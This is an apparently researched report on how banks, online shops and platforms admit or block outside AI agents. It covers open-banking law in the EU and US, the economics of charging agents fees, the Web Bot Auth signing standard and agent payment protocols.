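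China's version of Android is also unusually fragmented. Sacks explains that Google's services are not available there, so each phone maker supplies its own app store, cloud and assistant. No single company can build one route for agents on all Android phones in China, and no regulator can open such a route by ordering one company to do so, as the European Commission did with Google. ByteDance had to negotiate with one manufacturer after another and ended up on a phone that few people owned, so apps could refuse it and lose almost no customers. An app in America or Europe that refused every phone with Gemini would lose far more. That risk protects Google's agent much better than it protects a small company's agent.

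The rest could happen almost anywhere. An American bank would have the same trouble telling an agent's taps from its customer's, and its servers could refuse the login just as easily. Even in the EU, a phone maker's permission doesn't bind the companies whose apps run on the phone. The Chinese apps didn't act unusually fast by American standards either, since Amazon blocked Muse within days. But Muse's users could still buy from other shops, while owners of the first Doubao phone had trouble using WeChat.

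## How bank data moved from scraping to licensed access

Banks have argued about outside software accessing customers' accounts for longer than almost any other industry. Since the late 1990s, budgeting services have logged in to bank websites with their users' passwords and copied the balances, much as Muse logs in to shops today. Banks complained, blocked some of the services, and eventually built a separate way for outside software to get the data. This change has taken more than twenty years and isn't finished. In Europe, a law opened accounts to outside services, while in the United States, banks and the companies seeking the data mostly arranged access by contract.

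### Logging in with the customer's password

Suppose a customer has a checking account at one bank and a credit card from another, and wants an app to show how much they have left to spend this month. Under the old method, the customer typed both passwords into the app. The app usually passed them to a data aggregator, a company such as Plaid or Yodlee that connects many apps to many banks. The aggregator stored the passwords, logged in as the customer, and copied the balances and purchases from the pages. When a bank redesigned its website, the aggregator's software could stop working until someone rewrote it.

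Banks objected mainly because a password gave an app the same access as the customer. An app that only needed to read a balance might also have been able to move money. The customer couldn't limit this access, and the surest way to end it was to change the password, which also cut off every other app. An aggregator that stored millions of passwords was an obvious target for thieves, and its logins from data centers somewhat resembled those of thieves. Banks also had a commercial reason to object, since an app that sees what someone pays in credit card interest can recommend a cheaper card.

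The services replied that customers were entitled to their own records and had no better way to share them. That was true for most of this period, and it made blocking unpopular. In late 2015 several large American banks, including JPMorgan, cut off or slowed some aggregators, and users' balances on budgeting sites stopped updating. The interruptions were mostly temporary.

German banks' standard terms forbade customers to type their login details into another company's website. This hindered Sofort, a service that paid online shops by logging in to the shopper's bank. In 2016 Germany's competition authority ruled that these terms illegally restricted competition, and it did not accept that security required such a broad ban. Amazon's Conditions of Use restrict agents in a similar way, though no competition authority has ruled on them.

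### Approval at the bank

The newer method replaces the shared password with the kind of revocable token that agents use with an API. It works in four steps:

1. The budgeting app sends the customer to the bank's own website or app.
2. The customer logs in there, and the bank shows what the budgeting app wants, such as the balance and a year of transactions from one account.
3. If the customer agrees, the bank issues a token to the app or its aggregator.
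4. The app sends the token with each later request, and the bank returns only the data that the token covers.

The app never receives the password, and the customer can cancel one app's access without affecting the others. If thieves steal the token, they can read some transactions but can't empty the account.

The token also gives the bank more power. When a company requests data through the bank's own interface, the bank knows which company it is and can refuse, limit or charge it, without first having to detect it as it would a scraper, which is difficult. Token access is more secure, but it leaves open who sets the terms, and Europe and the United States answered that differently.

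### Europe's right of access

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, known as PSD2, took effect in January 2018. It covers two kinds of service. Account information services read balances and transactions, and payment initiation services ask the bank to send a payment from the customer's account. A firm needs approval from a national regulator to offer either one. If the customer agrees, the bank must give the approved firm access to the account. The bank can't require a contract first, so in practice it can't charge for basic access.

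In return for this right of access, the firm has to identify itself to the bank every time it connects. European scrapers had previously hidden their identity. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify Comet's assistant but did not offer a right of access in return.

The hardest argument was about whether scraping should remain as a fallback. In early 2017 the European Banking Authority, which drafted the technical rules, wanted scraping to end wherever a bank had built a dedicated interface. Financial technology companies (fintechs) argued that a bank would have little reason to make the interface work well if they had no other way in. The European Commission partly agreed and proposed letting fintechs return to the customer website when the interface failed. The banking authority thought this would burden banks with two systems.

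Under the final rules, which applied from September 2019, a bank with a dedicated interface also had to let identified firms use its customer website as a fallback, unless a regulator exempted the bank because its interface had proved reliable. This was a sensible compromise, because banks had to show that the new route worked before they could close the old one. A month before the deadline, Germany's financial regulator declined to exempt banks because their interfaces weren't ready.

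The Commission proposed PSD2's successor, the Payment Services Regulation, in June 2023, and negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025. Under the Commission's proposal, nearly every bank would have to offer a dedicated interface but would no longer have to maintain a permanent fallback. If the interface failed and the bank offered no quick alternative, a firm could ask its regulator for permission to connect through the interface the bank's customers use. Scraping would therefore become an emergency measure, about a decade after PSD2 became law. Banks would also have to give customers a dashboard that lists each firm's access and lets them withdraw it.

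### American contracts and the section 1033 rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, entitles American customers to electronic information about their accounts. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) did not finish the rule to carry it out until October 2024. It had started work on the rule in 2016, according to American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule*.

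JPMorgan signed an early data-sharing agreement in 2017 with Intuit, which then owned the budgeting service Mint, and many other banks and aggregators followed. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Open Banking Regulation in 2026* (2026) lists what such contracts settle, including who pays when something goes wrong, insurance, audits, technical service levels and fees, most of which scraping left unsettled.

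The 2024 rule would have turned this private arrangement into a duty. Banks would have had to build an interface and share, free of charge, balances, transactions, upcoming bills and account numbers with any "authorized third party" the customer chose. The third party could have used the data only as reasonably needed for its service, and Mondaq's *CFPB Reopens Its Open Banking Rule for Comment* notes that it would have needed separate consent for targeted advertising or resale. Access would have lapsed after a year unless the customer renewed it. Banking Dive reported that the largest banks had until April 2026 to comply, the smallest covered banks had until 2030, and those with less than $850 million in assets were exempt. A JPMorgan spokesperson called the rule "open season for more fraud and scams".

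A Kentucky bank and two banking groups sued on the day the CFPB finalized the rule. After the presidency changed hands, the CFPB sided with the banks, and in May 2025 it asked the court to strike the rule down. Two months later it reversed itself again and said it would write a new one. By then only a fintech trade group was still defending the original. JPMorgan and other banks had begun charging for data before this second reversal, and Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* suggests that lobbying by aggregators may have contributed to it.

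### Who counts as a customer's representative

On October 29, 2025, Judge Danny Reeves of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the agency finishes reconsidering it. His *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) rests largely on the meaning of "representative" in Dodd-Frank, where "consumer" also covers a person's "agent, trustee, or representative". The fintechs argued that an app is a representative in the ordinary sense, because it acts for the customer who authorized it. Reeves noted that agents and trustees owe a duty of loyalty to the person they act for, and he read "representative" to mean somebody in a similar position. Under that reading, a commercial app with ordinary terms of service probably doesn't qualify.

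Software can't be an agent in the legal sense, but the company that runs a personal agent might be, if it accepted a duty to act in the user's interest. Under Reeves's reading, the company would then have a better claim to the data than a budgeting app has. Earning commissions on the products its agent recommends could conflict with that duty.

Reeves also faulted the CFPB for not considering how four parts of the rule would together affect security. The rule required banks to share the details needed to start payments, gave them much of the responsibility for checking third parties, let them refuse access only on narrow grounds, and did not ban scraping. He set out both sides' arguments on fees without deciding between them.

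The replacement has moved slowly. The CFPB asked for comments in August 2025 and received 13,979 letters, thousands of them form letters, according to American Banker. It had planned to put changes into effect without the usual consultation but dropped that plan in January, Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Returns to Full Open-Banking Rewrite After Cash Infusion* (2026) reported. In early August 2026 it sent a proposal to the White House for review without publishing the text. Such a review normally takes up to 90 days, and public comment comes afterward, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026).

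Reeves's injunction lasts until that process ends. The 2024 rule is still in the federal code, and Consumer Finance Monitor points out that state officials could try to enforce it, since the injunction names only the CFPB. Banks would have a good argument against enforcement, because Reeves also wrote that the appropriate course was to postpone the rule itself.

### What JPMorgan charges for

In 2025 JPMorgan told data aggregators that they would have to pay for access to its customers' data. The bank had found that only 13 percent of data requests came from customers making transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). Its dispute with Plaid, one of the aggregators, ended with Plaid agreeing to pay for access.

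The 13 percent figure supports charging something for constant background requests, which cost the bank money when the customer may not have the app open. But some services need background requests, such as those that warn customers before an account is overdrawn. The figure also doesn't help determine a fair price. The CFPB banned fees in 2024 partly because banks have an incentive to use them to keep competitors out, and it said nobody had offered a workable standard for a reasonable fee.

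*CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Spotlights Data-Access Fees* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing the law firm Ballard Spahr, reports that the CFPB is now considering a compromise under which banks might have to answer a certain number of requests free and could charge after that. An agent that checks a balance every hour would use up a free allowance much faster than an app its user opens twice a week. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reports that experts expect either the banks or the fintechs to sue, whatever the CFPB decides.

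Two other proposals would help the fintechs. A New York bill, still in committee in June, would forbid access fees, cover all consumer financial products and fine violators up to $10,000 per violation. In Congress, the GUARD Financial Data Act would protect scraping with customers' passwords, which Europe is ending, as a second route alongside interfaces. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, aggregators would have to explain the risks and let customers opt out, and banks couldn't refuse access for customers who hadn't opted out.

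### How many people switched, and how fast

Some of the best data on the European approach comes from Britain, which adopted PSD2 before leaving the EU. Its competition authority also made the nine largest banks build interfaces to a common standard. In January 2020, two years after the launch, the body that runs the system counted a million users. It counted 10 million in July 2024 and 15 million a year later. It reports that the interfaces have been available more than 99 percent of the time in recent years. That could still mean several hours of failure a month, and the figure doesn't reflect customers who give up during the approval steps.

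The CFPB estimated in 2023 that at least 100 million Americans had given a third party access to their financial accounts. That is a larger share of the population than in Britain, and it happened without an enforceable right of access. But the American figure includes people whose apps still scraped. The CFPB estimated that scraping accounted for about half of all access attempts in 2022, more than a decade after Dodd-Frank. The Financial Data Exchange, an industry group that maintains a common American standard, counted 114 million connections using the standard in 2025, though one person can have several.

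| | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who can connect | Any licensed firm, with the customer's consent | Firms with a contract, and firms that scrape |
| Does the firm identify itself? | Yes, by law | Yes under a contract, often not when scraping |
| Can the bank charge? | Not for the basic access | Yes |
| Can the firm start a payment at the bank? | Yes, if licensed for it | Only if the bank agrees |
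| Scraping | An emergency fallback under the proposed regulation | Still common |

Both approaches were slow. Europe took almost four years to go from passing the directive to applying its technical rules, and several more to make the interfaces dependable. American contracts began earlier and reached more people, but smaller banks lagged, and Consumer Finance Monitor still described scraping as prevalent in June 2026.

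### Whether an AI agent may pay

A customer might want an agent to pay the electricity bill from a bank account. In Europe, the agent's maker could get a license for payment initiation or work through a firm that has one. PSD2 doesn't distinguish between payments prepared by a person and those prepared by an AI model. The agent can fill in the transfer, but the customer generally has to approve each payment with two proofs of identity, such as a phone and a fingerprint.

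Britain has a partial way around this. With a variable recurring payment, the customer approves a payee and a spending limit once, and the licensed firm can then make payments within that limit. The nine largest banks must offer these payments for moving money between a customer's own accounts. They would suit an agent because the bank enforces the limit even if somebody tricks the agent.

PSD2 also assigns liability for unauthorized payments. The bank first refunds the customer, and can recover the money from the initiation firm if that firm was at fault. But if a customer approves a transfer that a manipulated agent prepared, the ordinary refund rule may not help, because the customer did authorize the payment.

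In the United States, section 1033 concerns information. For payments, the 2024 rule only required banks to share account and routing numbers, which a company can use to collect a payment through the ordinary transfer system. The rule left the payment to other laws and gave nobody a right to operate the customer's account. An American agent making a payment through a bank's website therefore has no access right to rely on, whatever the CFPB decides about data.

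Citi does not let outside AI agents log in or make transactions, though customers can still give certain data services limited read-only access (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*). Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account and is limiting agents while it works out who is liable. JPMorgan says it will block outside agents until it has built its own protections.

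These bans don't stop every agent. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that major banks have detected agents inside accounts, usually because customers handed over their passwords, and that many banks can't tell whether the user directed what the agent did. Some agents have contacted call centers. Morgan Stanley, which has started blocking outside agents, said it had not seen any "rogue" ones on its platforms. According to Mills, most banks now allow agents read-only access or are moving toward it. This is much how banks came to treat budgeting apps.

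Liability is a good reason to stop there, but banks also have money at stake. A household with $10,000 in a checking account at the national average rate of 0.1 percent earns $10 a year. If an agent moved the money to an account that pays 4 percent, the household would earn $400. *AI帮储户多赚钱，银行却慌了* (张雅琦, 2026), drawing on the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3 percent on those deposits would cost the three banks about $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined profit. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions and think the question of liability may need legislation.

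Britain requires its largest banks to allow transfers of idle cash between a customer's own accounts. The rule depends on a licensed firm, a fixed limit and a known destination, so American banks could admit agents on similar terms without giving them full control of an account. They have so far refused, which is understandable on security grounds because the tools are new, but the refusal will be harder to defend in a few years. Lawyers already expect lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*.

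### How far the comparison holds for shops and social networks

Licensed access was easier to set up in banking than it would be in most other services. A balance means the same thing at every bank, so a standard format was fairly easy to agree on. Shopping data is harder to standardize because it includes sizes, substitutions, coupons and returns, and social networks hold messages from other people who never agreed to share them. Financial regulators also already supervised the banks and could license the firms that wanted access. Nobody licenses shopping agents, and no regulator can order an ordinary shop to build an interface for them.

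Shops also have an incentive that banks lacked, because a shopping agent brings them orders, while a budgeting app creates costs for a bank and may show its customers a competitor's loan offer. Many shops may therefore open an interface voluntarily, and sooner than banks did. This applies less to a marketplace like Amazon, which also earns money from advertising, and hardly at all to a social network.

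The American history is the closer guide for services where no regulator requires access. Aggregators had bargaining power because they could keep scraping if a bank's terms were too harsh, and banks offered data for free because they wanted customers to stop sharing their passwords. In October 2023, JPMorgan announced that it had moved outside apps from scraping to its own interface. Less than two years later, when aggregators had no other way to get the data, it started asking them to pay.

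## Admission on terms: signed agents, contracts and fees

A company that can keep outside software off its platform can also charge for access, as JPMorgan did with data aggregators. Online shops now have the same choice with agents. Amazon has so far refused them, while other shops admit some agents on conditions and may pay for the customers those agents bring.

### When agents are worth admitting

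As a matter of simple arithmetic, a shop should admit agents if:

> margin on extra sales + fees received > lost advertising + fraud and support costs

The margin is what the shop keeps from a sale after paying for the goods and the delivery. Only the margin on sales the shop would otherwise have missed counts as a gain. If an agent orders toothpaste that its user would have bought there anyway, the shop gains nothing and loses the chance to show the user advertisements.

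Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 visits from agents bring a shop $1,000 of extra sales, of which it keeps $100. The shop loses the $150 of advertising revenue that people doing the same shopping by hand would have brought in, and fraud checks, disputed orders and customer service cost it another $20. It ends up $70 worse off, so it should refuse the agents unless their makers pay it more than $70, or 7 cents a visit.

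A shop that sells no advertising would gain $80 from the same visits. It could pay the agents' makers a commission of up to $80 without losing money, so either side could be the one paying the fee.

Better ways of identifying agents mostly reduce the cost of fraud and support. Even if they removed all $20 of that cost, the shop with advertising would still lose $50. A shop like this may therefore refuse agents that identify themselves, even if its complaints about unidentified agents are sincere.

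The result also depends on how many people use agents. When a shop refuses a popular agent, some users will let it buy elsewhere, and the shop loses those orders. In the example, the shop would gain from admitting agents without a fee once they brought in more than $170 of extra margin.

The rule leaves out a major worry that customers will come to deal only with the agent and stop caring which shop fills the order. Nobody can reliably estimate what that would cost a shop, but a shop building its own agent probably gives it a lot of weight.

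### Why Amazon says no, for now

Amazon has more advertising revenue to lose than any other retailer. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about 10 percent of its revenue, according to TechSpot. EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites* reports $19.8 billion for the second quarter of 2026. Amazon has argued that it must filter out false ad views from AI traffic before it charges advertisers, so agents may raise its costs as well as reduce its income.

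Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said at a conference on November 17 that the company had not ruled out admitting outside agents, but that they would have to give customers a good experience and there would have to be a fair exchange of value. He also said Amazon was talking to each of the companies concerned, 杨 reported. A "fair exchange of value" could mean a fee, a share of advertising revenue or access to data about what users ask for, all of which would fit the rule.

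Jassy is less convincing on the quality of agents. He criticized shopping agents like Meta's Muse about a month after Amazon blocked Muse (Herrera, *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'*, 2026). He also said that very few customers use outside agents (iProUP, *CEO de Amazon desestima a los agentes de compras con IA*, 2026). That is probably true, but one reason is that the agents can't shop at Amazon.

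Amazon says its own agents are doing well, with more than 400 million users of Alexa for Shopping in a year (Constantin, 2026, *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse*). That figure includes everyone who used the assistant, many of whom may only have asked it a question. Jassy expects most people who shop with an agent to use one that works with a retailer they like, because the retailer already has their past orders, address and card.

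Amazon has been less careful about other shops' consent. Its Shop Direct program shows products from other retailers' websites, and its Buy for Me agent can order some of these products. In January, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some retailers had found their products on Amazon after choosing not to sell there. Emi Moon, who runs a digital art brand, found her whole catalog listed and had to email Amazon to opt out. Jassy now argues that every retailer should have the right to decide how it deals with agents, a reasonable principle that Amazon did not follow when it listed Moon's products without asking.

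Amazon lets merchants who sell through its store use outside software. According to EcomCrew's *Amazon Just Banned AI Agents From Its Seller Platform*, a seller agreement that took effect on March 4, 2026, requires automated tools to identify themselves, follow Amazon's agent policy and stop if Amazon asks. Despite the article's title, the agreement sets conditions for agents rather than banning them. The wording still worried some sellers, one of whom asked on Amazon's seller forum whether a service that claims refunds for lost stock would count as an agent.

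In September Amazon went further and released a plugin that brings its seller assistant into other companies' AI tools, with a test version for Anthropic's Claude (Westmoreland 2026, *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant*). The rule explains the difference fairly well, because a tool that restocks a seller's inventory doesn't replace a shopper who would have seen advertisements, and it may help the seller sell more, which earns Amazon commission.

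Amazon may also find ways to earn advertising money outside its own store. *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* (Hale, 2026) reports that Amazon's advertisers can now buy space in ChatGPT. Amazon presumably earns something from this, and a similar arrangement could replace part of what it would lose to a shopping agent.

### How the rule fits four other companies

Shopify, which provides the software for millions of independent online stores, has almost no advertising revenue to lose. It earns money from subscriptions and a cut of payments, so it benefits from almost any extra order. It now openly welcomes outside agents, but it was more cautious in July 2025, when it added a notice to its stores' robots.txt files that forbade "buy-for-me" agents from completing a payment without a final review by a person. It pointed developers to its own checkout tools instead.

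eBay has taken a harder line. From February 20, 2026, its terms forbid buy-for-me agents and AI bots that place orders without human review, while it develops an agent of its own, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and eBay block third-party AI tools*. The terms leave room for agents that eBay has approved. They don't show how many unapproved ones eBay manages to stop.

Walmart sells through ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Its advertising business is growing but brings in less than 1 percent of its revenue. Walmart chose its partners, and those deals don't give a small company's agent any access.

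Instacart, the grocery delivery company, has let customers plan a meal, fill a basket and pay inside ChatGPT since December 2025.

| Company | Advertising as a share of revenue | Outside shopping agents | Its own agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About 10% | Refused, though talks continue | Alexa for Shopping and Buy for Me |
| eBay | About 16% | Forbidden to order without human review, unless eBay approves | In development |
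| Instacart | About 28% | ChatGPT admitted through Instacart's app there | Cart Assistant |
| Walmart | Under 1% | Selected partners admitted | Sparky |
| Shopify | Very little | Welcomed through its own tools | Sidekick, for merchants |

The shares are for 2024 or 2025, depending on the company. Instacart has the largest advertising share of the five, so it would be the most hostile to agents if only advertising mattered. But it also charges for delivery and service, so it earns more from each extra order than its advertising share suggests. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a dinner recipe may not have been planning to use Instacart, whereas many people who ask an agent to buy batteries would have gone to Amazon anyway.

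This is only a rough test, because none of the five publishes how many of its agent orders are extra, but it suggests that small shops will be friendlier to agents than large marketplaces. EMARKETER also expects smaller sellers to welcome agents that bring in sales, even if agents push prices down by comparing every shop. Some large shops without much advertising may ask only that agents be honest about what they are. Home Depot's chief information officer has said the company is willing to accept agents in its online store but wants them to identify themselves before they shop.

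### How a signed request works

Home Depot's condition requires a name that an impostor can't copy. Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard for this purpose. Its current text, Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, comes from engineers at Cloudflare and Google. Suppose an AI company's agent wants to open a page at a hardware store:

1. The company creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
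2. The agent uses the private key to sign parts of its request. The signature covers at least the store's domain name or the page's full address, as well as the address of the public key and the times when the signature was created and will expire.
3. The store, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, fetches the public key and keeps a copy for later visits.
4. The store checks the signature against the key and then applies its own rules, which may be to admit the agent, limit it or refuse it.

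Anyone can type "Google-Agent" into a user-agent string, but producing a valid signature requires the private key. Signing also lets the agent's maker change internet addresses without losing its reputation.

A valid signature shows only that the request came from somebody who holds a key published at a certain web address. If the address belongs to OpenAI's main website, the store can reasonably conclude that OpenAI stands behind the agent, but with an unfamiliar domain it learns only that this is the same party as last time. Meunier and Major state that the signature doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether anyone authorized the request.

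The signature also doesn't show that a customer asked for anything. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, excluded identifying users from the scope of this project. If a malicious web page tricks a signed agent into buying ten drills, the agent's signature will still be valid.

Another weakness when agents make purchases is that the signature doesn't have to cover the content of the order. If it covers only the store's domain name, someone who copies it could attach it to a different request to the same store until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Encrypted connections make signatures difficult to steal, and agents can choose to sign more of each request. But Singh, who built software for the standard, found no site or service that checked whether a signature had already been used (*Hosted Key Directories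 for Web Bot Auth*, 2026).

A signature also makes an agent easier to block, because it identifies the agent. Cloudflare runs a remote browser for other companies' agents, and that browser signs its requests. According to Lee in *The age of agents*, Cloudflare always gives the browser a bot score of 1, which means its traffic is certainly automated.

### The problem of an agent at home

Large companies can sign requests easily, but signing is harder for an open-source agent that thousands of people download and run on their own computers. Its developers can't include one private key in the download, because anybody could extract the key and pose as the agent. Each user would need a separate key pair and somewhere to publish the public key. As Singh points out, people who run agents from a home network often have no permanent web address.

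Personal agents can gain admission through a company that signs for them, as in Cloudflare's program for signed agents, announced in August 2025. An operator fills in a form, agrees to a policy and appears in Cloudflare's directory once approved. The first group included ChatGPT's agent, two companies that rent out remote browsers, and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Goose shows that an open-source project can take part, but it had Block, a large company, behind it. An agent that depends on a hosting company's signature loses its identity if it moves to another host.

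Singh proposes hosted directories, in which one organization publishes the public keys of many small operators while each operator keeps its own private key. Most small websites similarly pay someone else to handle their domain names. But at least one major service that checks signatures treats all the keys in a directory as a single agent, so one badly behaved member could get the rest blocked. Giving each member a separate address would solve this. Singh works on such a service, so he has an interest in the idea.

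Cloudflare has proposed a registry format to address a similar problem at Amazon, which hosts other businesses' agents on its AgentCore service and wants each customer to have its own signature. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) defines a registry as a list of addresses where sites can find descriptions of agents. Anyone could publish such a list. One of the paper's three authors works at Amazon, so the company is helping to write the rules for identifying outside shopping agents even though it refuses them.

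Separate keys also create a privacy problem. If only one person's agent uses a key, every shop that sees the key can recognize that person. Meunier and Major advise that keys should represent a company or a product rather than an individual, but when someone runs their own agent at home, a key that represents the agent may also identify that person.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, suggest a way around this. An organization that sites trust would check an agent's operator and issue a credential. The agent could prove to a shop that it holds a credential from that organization without revealing which credential it is. The shop could still limit how often each agent visits, but it couldn't single out one agent to ban and would have more trouble tracing patterns of abuse. That may suit a site that mainly worries about load, but a shop trying to trace a fraudulent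 order would want more information.

### The worry about choke points

*DRAFT Charter*, the proposal for the IETF's working group, said that the design should not create new "choke points" around the identity of bots. The charter that the IETF approved is weaker. According to *Web Bot Auth*, the group will consider the burden on bots and websites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks".

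The group still disagrees about how serious the risk is. *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots* (Nottingham, 2026) records the concern that sites will end up demanding a signature from every bot, which would make new bots harder to introduce and favor companies that are already large. Some participants also object to giving sites a more precise way to refuse software that people choose to use, while others think sites need one because they receive so much AI traffic.

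The protocol doesn't require a central authority, since anyone with a website can publish a key. But a shop has no time to investigate thousands of unfamiliar addresses, so it will probably accept the list its traffic provider recommends. The provider can then become a choke point. Meunier and Major write that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is a bot or has something to hide, but they can't make sites follow that advice.

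The standard is not finished, although the working group's charter called for the main specification to go for final review in April 2026. The group's first version of the draft, by Meunier and Major, is dated September 1 and will expire on March 5, 2027, unless the group replaces or approves it first.

Companies started using it anyway. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* lists OpenAI and Amazon's AgentCore among the signers of requests, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai among the verifiers, but describes the standard as still niche on the open web. The early start has caused some confusion, as Singh found in July when at least one major verifier rejected the format the draft now requires for the key's address and accepted only an older one.

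### What the payment schemes prove

Before a shop ships a $900 television ordered by an agent, it needs to know which company runs the agent, whether the customer agreed to the purchase, and whether it will get paid. Several groups have built schemes that provide part of this information.

OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. ChatGPT sends the basket to the store, and the store replies with the price, tax and delivery options. After the user confirms, ChatGPT passes on a payment token that works only at that store and only up to a set amount. The store charges the token through its usual payment company and can decline the order. The store can tell that the request came from OpenAI and that the token is valid, but it has to trust OpenAI that the user confirmed the purchase.

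Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same month, is meant to provide that missing evidence. The user signs a digital "mandate". If the user is present, the mandate covers the final basket and its price. If the agent will buy something later, such as concert tickets when they go on sale, the user signs the instructions in advance, including a spending limit. The shop and the bank can check the signature if there is a dispute. The signature proves that the user approved a basket, but not that the agent had described the product accurately.

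The card networks already decide whom to trust with a card, and they are extending that business to agents. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on Web Bot Auth. A shop can check an agent's signature to see whether Visa has approved the agent and whether it is there to browse or to pay. The agent can also send details that help the shop recognize an existing customer. Mastercard's Agent Pay registers agents and replaces the card number with a token tied to a particular agent. In March 2026 Mastercard added Verifiable Intent, a signed record of what the customer authorized, which it developed with Google.

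| Scheme | What the shop can check | What it still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Which published key signed the request | The user's consent and the payment |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | That the order came through an approved AI company, with a token for this shop and amount | That the user confirmed |
| Agent Payments Protocol | That the user signed this basket, or signed limits that allow it | That the agent gave the user accurate information |
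| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | That Visa approved the agent, and whether it is browsing or paying | That the agent chose what the user wanted |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | That a registered agent is using a token issued for it | That the agent chose what the user wanted, unless there is a signed record |

An agent can also skip all of these. The single-use card number that Muse gets from Link works on any page that takes cards, and the shop may never learn that an agent was involved. This is convenient for the user, but if the order is wrong, the shop has no signed record of what the user asked for.

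Stronger evidence should reduce disputes, which are part of the fraud and support costs in the rule. But it leaves open who pays when a user approved one thing and expected another. The schemes also give their owners some control over which agents can shop. A company that Visa or Mastercard won't register could lose access to many stores at once, much as Google's certification program could shut an assistant out of Android apps.

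### Use, fees and a withdrawal

So far, the official routes have grown more slowly than their backers hoped. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout with the Agentic Commerce Protocol, starting with sellers on Etsy and promising to add more than a million Shopify stores. In March 2026, when few Shopify stores had gone live, it scaled the feature back and let merchants use their own checkouts.

Walmart's experience helps explain why. It had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, but its executive Daniel Danker said shoppers were only about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as when they clicked through to Walmart's site. Walmart then decided to put its own assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, which still lets it reach customers there but gives it much more control over what they see.

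The protocol remained in use after this change, but in Forter's count most agent purchases moved to stores' ordinary pages once Muse appeared. Forter doesn't publish totals, so the number of orders through protocols may still have grown. Muse grew faster because it could shop at stores that didn't support any protocol.

Shops have mostly paid the fees to AI companies. In January 2026 OpenAI was reported to charge Shopify merchants 4 percent of each sale, on top of the usual payment processing fee. The shop without advertising in the example would pay $40 on its $1,000 of extra sales, which is half of its $80 gain. But the fee also applies to orders the shop would have received anyway. If agents placed $2,000 of orders and only half were extra, the fee would be $80 and the shop would gain nothing.

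Amazon would want AI companies to pay it instead. In the example, the shop with advertising needed $70 per $1,000 of extra sales, or 7 percent. An AI company that hopes to collect 4 percent from shops is unlikely to pay a shop 7 percent unless its users insist on buying there. Amazon is one of the few shops whose customers might insist.

Cloudflare offers a simpler way to charge through Pay Per Crawl, which it began testing in July 2025. A site sets one price per page for AI crawlers. If a crawler requests a page without offering to pay, the site responds with the price and the message "402 Payment Required", which web designers had reserved decades earlier but hardly anyone had used. The crawler can then ask again and agree to pay, and Cloudflare collects the money for the site.

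This suits publishers, because pages are what they sell. It could work for agents too, if they identify themselves. At a dozen pages a visit, 1,000 visits come to 12,000 pages, so a charge of about 0.6 cents a page would cover the $70 loss in the example. But the charge would also apply to agents that buy a lot, and a shop would probably rather offer those a discount.

### How an official route can narrow

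A company that accepts a platform's terms for its agent also has to consider how long they will last. For years, Twitter let other companies build apps for reading and posting tweets. In January 2023 it cut off Tweetbot, Twitterrific and others without warning, and a week later it changed its developer agreement to forbid substitutes for its own app. It then ended most free access and charged $100 a month for a basic plan. Plans for large users reportedly started at $42,000 a month.

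Reddit gave its developers a little more notice. In the spring of 2023 it announced that it would charge for its API, and at the end of May it told Christian Selig, the developer of the popular app Apollo, that 50 million requests would cost $12,000. Apollo made about 7 billion requests a month, so Selig would have owed roughly $20 million a year. He closed the app on June 30. Thousands of Reddit communities went private in protest, but Reddit kept the prices, exempting only some apps for people with disabilities.

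Apollo's users didn't see Reddit's advertisements, so Reddit had a fair claim to some payment. Selig calculated that the new price was about $2.50 a month for an average Apollo user, while Reddit earned about 12 cents a month from its own average user. The comparison is a little unfair, because people who pay for a Reddit app probably use the site far more than most. But it is hard to justify a twentyfold gap as compensation for lost advertising, and the price removed Reddit's main competitors for its users' attention.

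Both companies had once encouraged outside apps because the apps helped them grow. Shops that welcome agents today may also change their minds once an agent brings fewer new customers and mostly places orders for existing ones. A contract with a fixed price and a long notice period would protect an AI company against this. Meta or OpenAI could probably negotiate one, but a small developer has to accept the standard terms, which usually let the platform change them.

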